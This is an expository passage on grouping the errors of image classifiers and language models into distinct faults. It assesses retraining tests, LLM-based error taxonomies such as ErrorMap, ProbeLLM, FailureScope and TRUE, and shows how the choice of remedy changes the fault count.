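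All these comparisons depend on the clusters being real faults. Researchers still assume they are. For example, *CAFD* (2026) describes a new method for finding faults in image classifiers and counts the faults with the clustering approach of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

### Retraining in place of a fix

Retraining is the closest equivalent to a software fix for a neural network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 85% of the images in one cluster to the original training data and retrained the network. They tested it on the remaining 15% of the cluster and on all the other clusters. If the errors in a cluster share a fault, the retrained network should get many of the held-out images right. Its accuracy on the other clusters should improve much less if they represent different faults.

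The team did this for the ten largest clusters of two networks, splitting each cluster at random five times. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on four kinds of data, using three randomly chosen clusters for each. The original network had misclassified every image in every cluster.

| Data and network | Accuracy on held-out part of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
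| Small photographs, ConvNet | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| Small photographs, ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

The gap is large in every row, so the clusters are clearly better than random groups. On average, retraining on 85% of a cluster corrected at least two-thirds of that cluster's held-out errors.

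This is weaker evidence than a software fix provides. Suppose a cluster contains two faults, one that makes the network read fours as nines and another that makes it read threes as eights. A random 85% of the cluster will include examples of both, so retraining on it can correct both faults, and accuracy on the held-out images will then rise just as it would for a single fault. This is like applying two software fixes at once and concluding that there was one bug. To detect the merger, researchers would have to retrain on the misread fours alone and check whether the threes improve.

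The test could also miss a fault that the algorithm has split into several clusters. In this imaginary example, each row gives the accuracy on three clusters after retraining on one of them.

| Retrained on | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 25% |
| B | 60% | 72% | 28% |
| C | 22% | 26% | 68% |

If retraining on either of two clusters, A and B, corrects the other almost as well as itself, they should probably count as one fault. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues report only the average over all the other clusters. With 187 clusters, if retraining on A improved B to 65% and the other 185 to 25%, the average would be 25.2%, which is too close to 25% to reveal B. Showing the effect of each cluster on every other would take 187 rounds of retraining for the ConvNet. Merging clusters would also require choosing a threshold for improvement, since the results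 are percentages, whereas a program either crashes or doesn't.

The improvement on other clusters, or spillover, makes that decision harder. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that correcting one fault may partly correct related ones, and that the clusters are imperfect. But the spillover for the ConvNet was nearly constant, between 27.1% and 28.6% whichever cluster they used. If it came mainly from related faults, each of the ten clusters would have to be related to many of the others. A general effect of retraining seems more likely, because many errors are narrow enough that a small change in the weights can reverse them, and retraining changes all the weights.

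Some of the clustered images, making up about 40% of the ConvNet's errors, also came from the training data. Every retraining run reused that data, so further training could have corrected these images directly. Useful controls would be to retrain without adding any errors and to retrain with the same number of errors drawn from many clusters. Subtracting the improvement in those runs would better show what one cluster contributes.

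Small clusters are even harder to test. The ConvNet's clusters contained about 15 errors on average, and 15% of that is only about two images. So there is little evidence about rare faults, which are the most important ones to preserve when searching for varied failures.

### Grouping the failures of language models

Most people who test a large language model can't retrain it, and its wrong answers can differ in much more than appearance. In 2026, several teams used other language models to describe the errors instead of relying only on general-purpose features.

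In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that 83 models made on 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of the failures, 7,049 in all. For each one, an analyst model received the question, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It broke the solution into steps, found the first major mistake and gave it a short label. A language model then read the labels in batches, combined them into categories and assigned each failure to one. This produced 17 categories, including computation errors, missing required elements, misread instructions and unjustified refusals.

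The categories covered about 95% of the failures. The rest were too unclear to analyse or belonged to rare or uninformative categories that the team left out. Sampling can also remove rare faults before the sorting begins. If a fault causes two failures and each has a 10% chance of being sampled, there is an 81% chance that both are missed.

The team tested the categories mainly with another language model. They gave it a failure, the assigned category and a second category chosen at random, and asked which category fit better. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an easy test because the random alternative is often obviously wrong, such as an unjustified refusal when the failure is a unit conversion error. Choosing from all 17 categories would be harder, and agreement between two models doesn't show that a person would agree.

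They also compared their results with expert categories for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Experts had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand: 39% reasoning, 35% missing knowledge, 12% calculation, 4% misunderstood questions and 10% other. The automatic method produced five categories with similar proportions, except that two of them corresponded to one manual category and there was no "other".

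Similar proportions don't prove that people and the model classify individual errors the same way. Suppose each attributes 40 out of 100 errors to faulty reasoning. The two sets of 40 could be identical or have no errors in common. If both had picked at random, about 16 errors would be in both sets. A stronger test would have experts and the model sort the same errors separately, then compare the results error by error.

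Looking only at the first major mistake keeps the method simple, but it can hide a second fault. If a model misreads a question and later adds two numbers wrongly, the failure counts as a misreading. Correcting the misreading might only expose the arithmetic error.

Other projects use different evidence to form groups:

- *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that clusters embeddings of failures with HDBSCAN. A language model then describes each cluster after seeing typical failures, along with failures near the edge of the cluster and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. These near misses help it work out where the weakness stops.
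- *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by how 18 models behave on them. Of 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, 1,253 were hard for the four leading models in the study. The researchers test the groups by predicting the failures of a model they had left out, which measures usefulness for prediction but not agreement with people.
- *TRUE* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes possible causes for wrong answers and merges similar ones. Researchers then add a suspected cause to problems that the tested model solved, or remove it from problems that it failed.

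Grouping by behaviour is limited when every model fails. All four leading models in *FailureScope* failed the same 836 of the 1,253 hard tasks, so their pass-or-fail results can't distinguish those tasks from one another. The researchers need weaker models, or other information about the tasks, to separate them.

The method in *TRUE* comes closest to a software fix, because it changes the supposed cause and checks whether the result changes. It changes the question instead of the model, so an outside tester could use it. It measures each cause's effect with Shapley values, which average the effect over every possible order of adding the causes.

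For example, a model might solve 90% of some word problems. Adding an irrelevant number lowers this to 70%, adding a double negative lowers it to 80%, and adding both lowers it to 30%. The irrelevant number lowers accuracy by 20 points if it is added first and by 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The double negative lowers accuracy by 10 or 40 points, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the whole drop of 60 points. But the large combined effect makes it unclear whether the model has two separate weaknesses or one general difficulty with complicated questions.

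### One hundred bad answers

People could agree on the cause of each failure and still count the faults differently. For example, a reviewer might sort 100 bad answers from a general-purpose assistant by topic and by kind of mistake.

| Topic | Wrong arithmetic | Outdated fact | Ignored part of the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Taxes | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
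| Travel | 3 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| Cooking | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Sport | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 52 | 32 | 16 | 100 |

The reviewer would count five faults by grouping the answers by topic, three by grouping them by mistake, and 13 by counting each combination of topic and mistake that occurs. Grouping the questions by their embeddings would probably give something close to the five topics, while an analyst model that looks for the first mistake in each answer would give something closer to the three kinds of mistake.

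How failures are grouped also affects which ones an expert reads. Someone who reads one random answer from each topic has a 35% chance of missing every answer in which the assistant ignored part of the question. That chance is 41% for someone who reads five answers picked at random from the whole collection, so sorting by topic hardly helps. Reading one answer from each kind of mistake covers every kind with only three answers.

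Whether to group errors by kind of mistake or by topic depends on the fix. If the developers give the assistant a calculator, they may correct all 52 arithmetic errors at once, whether they concern drugs or cakes, so those errors can be treated as one fault. But if they decide that the assistant should refer every question about doses to a pharmacist, it makes more sense to group by topic, because one rule deals with all 30 answers about doses, including three with outdated facts and three that ignored part of the question.

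Outdated facts could count as one fault or four, depending on the remedy. A web search tool might correct all 32. If the developers instead connect the assistant to a separate database for each topic, they need four, for drugs, taxes, travel and sport. Adding a calculator and some extra training on following the whole question would bring the total to six remedies, and therefore six faults, for the same 100 answers.

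Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of errors on three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning had little to do with reasoning. These errors included miscounting and leaving out parts of the answer. A developer who grouped them by what the questions were supposed to test might spend months improving the model's reasoning when a calculator or clearer instructions would have corrected many of them.

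Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that a fault may lie in the training data, the model's definition or the training software. More examples may help with a fault in the data, but they won't repair a bug in the software. In the eye-tracking case, engineers could correct some failures by retraining, while others required adding an output category or improving the simulator that generated the images. If the network has no way to answer "middle center", all the images that need this answer belong in the same group, however different they look.

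Developers often don't know how to fix the errors when they start sorting them. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) recommends that engineers first inspect the clusters for major problems, such as a missing output category, then retrain, and change the network itself if accuracy doesn't improve enough. Each attempt can change the grouping, because errors that remain after retraining may need a different fix from others in the same cluster.
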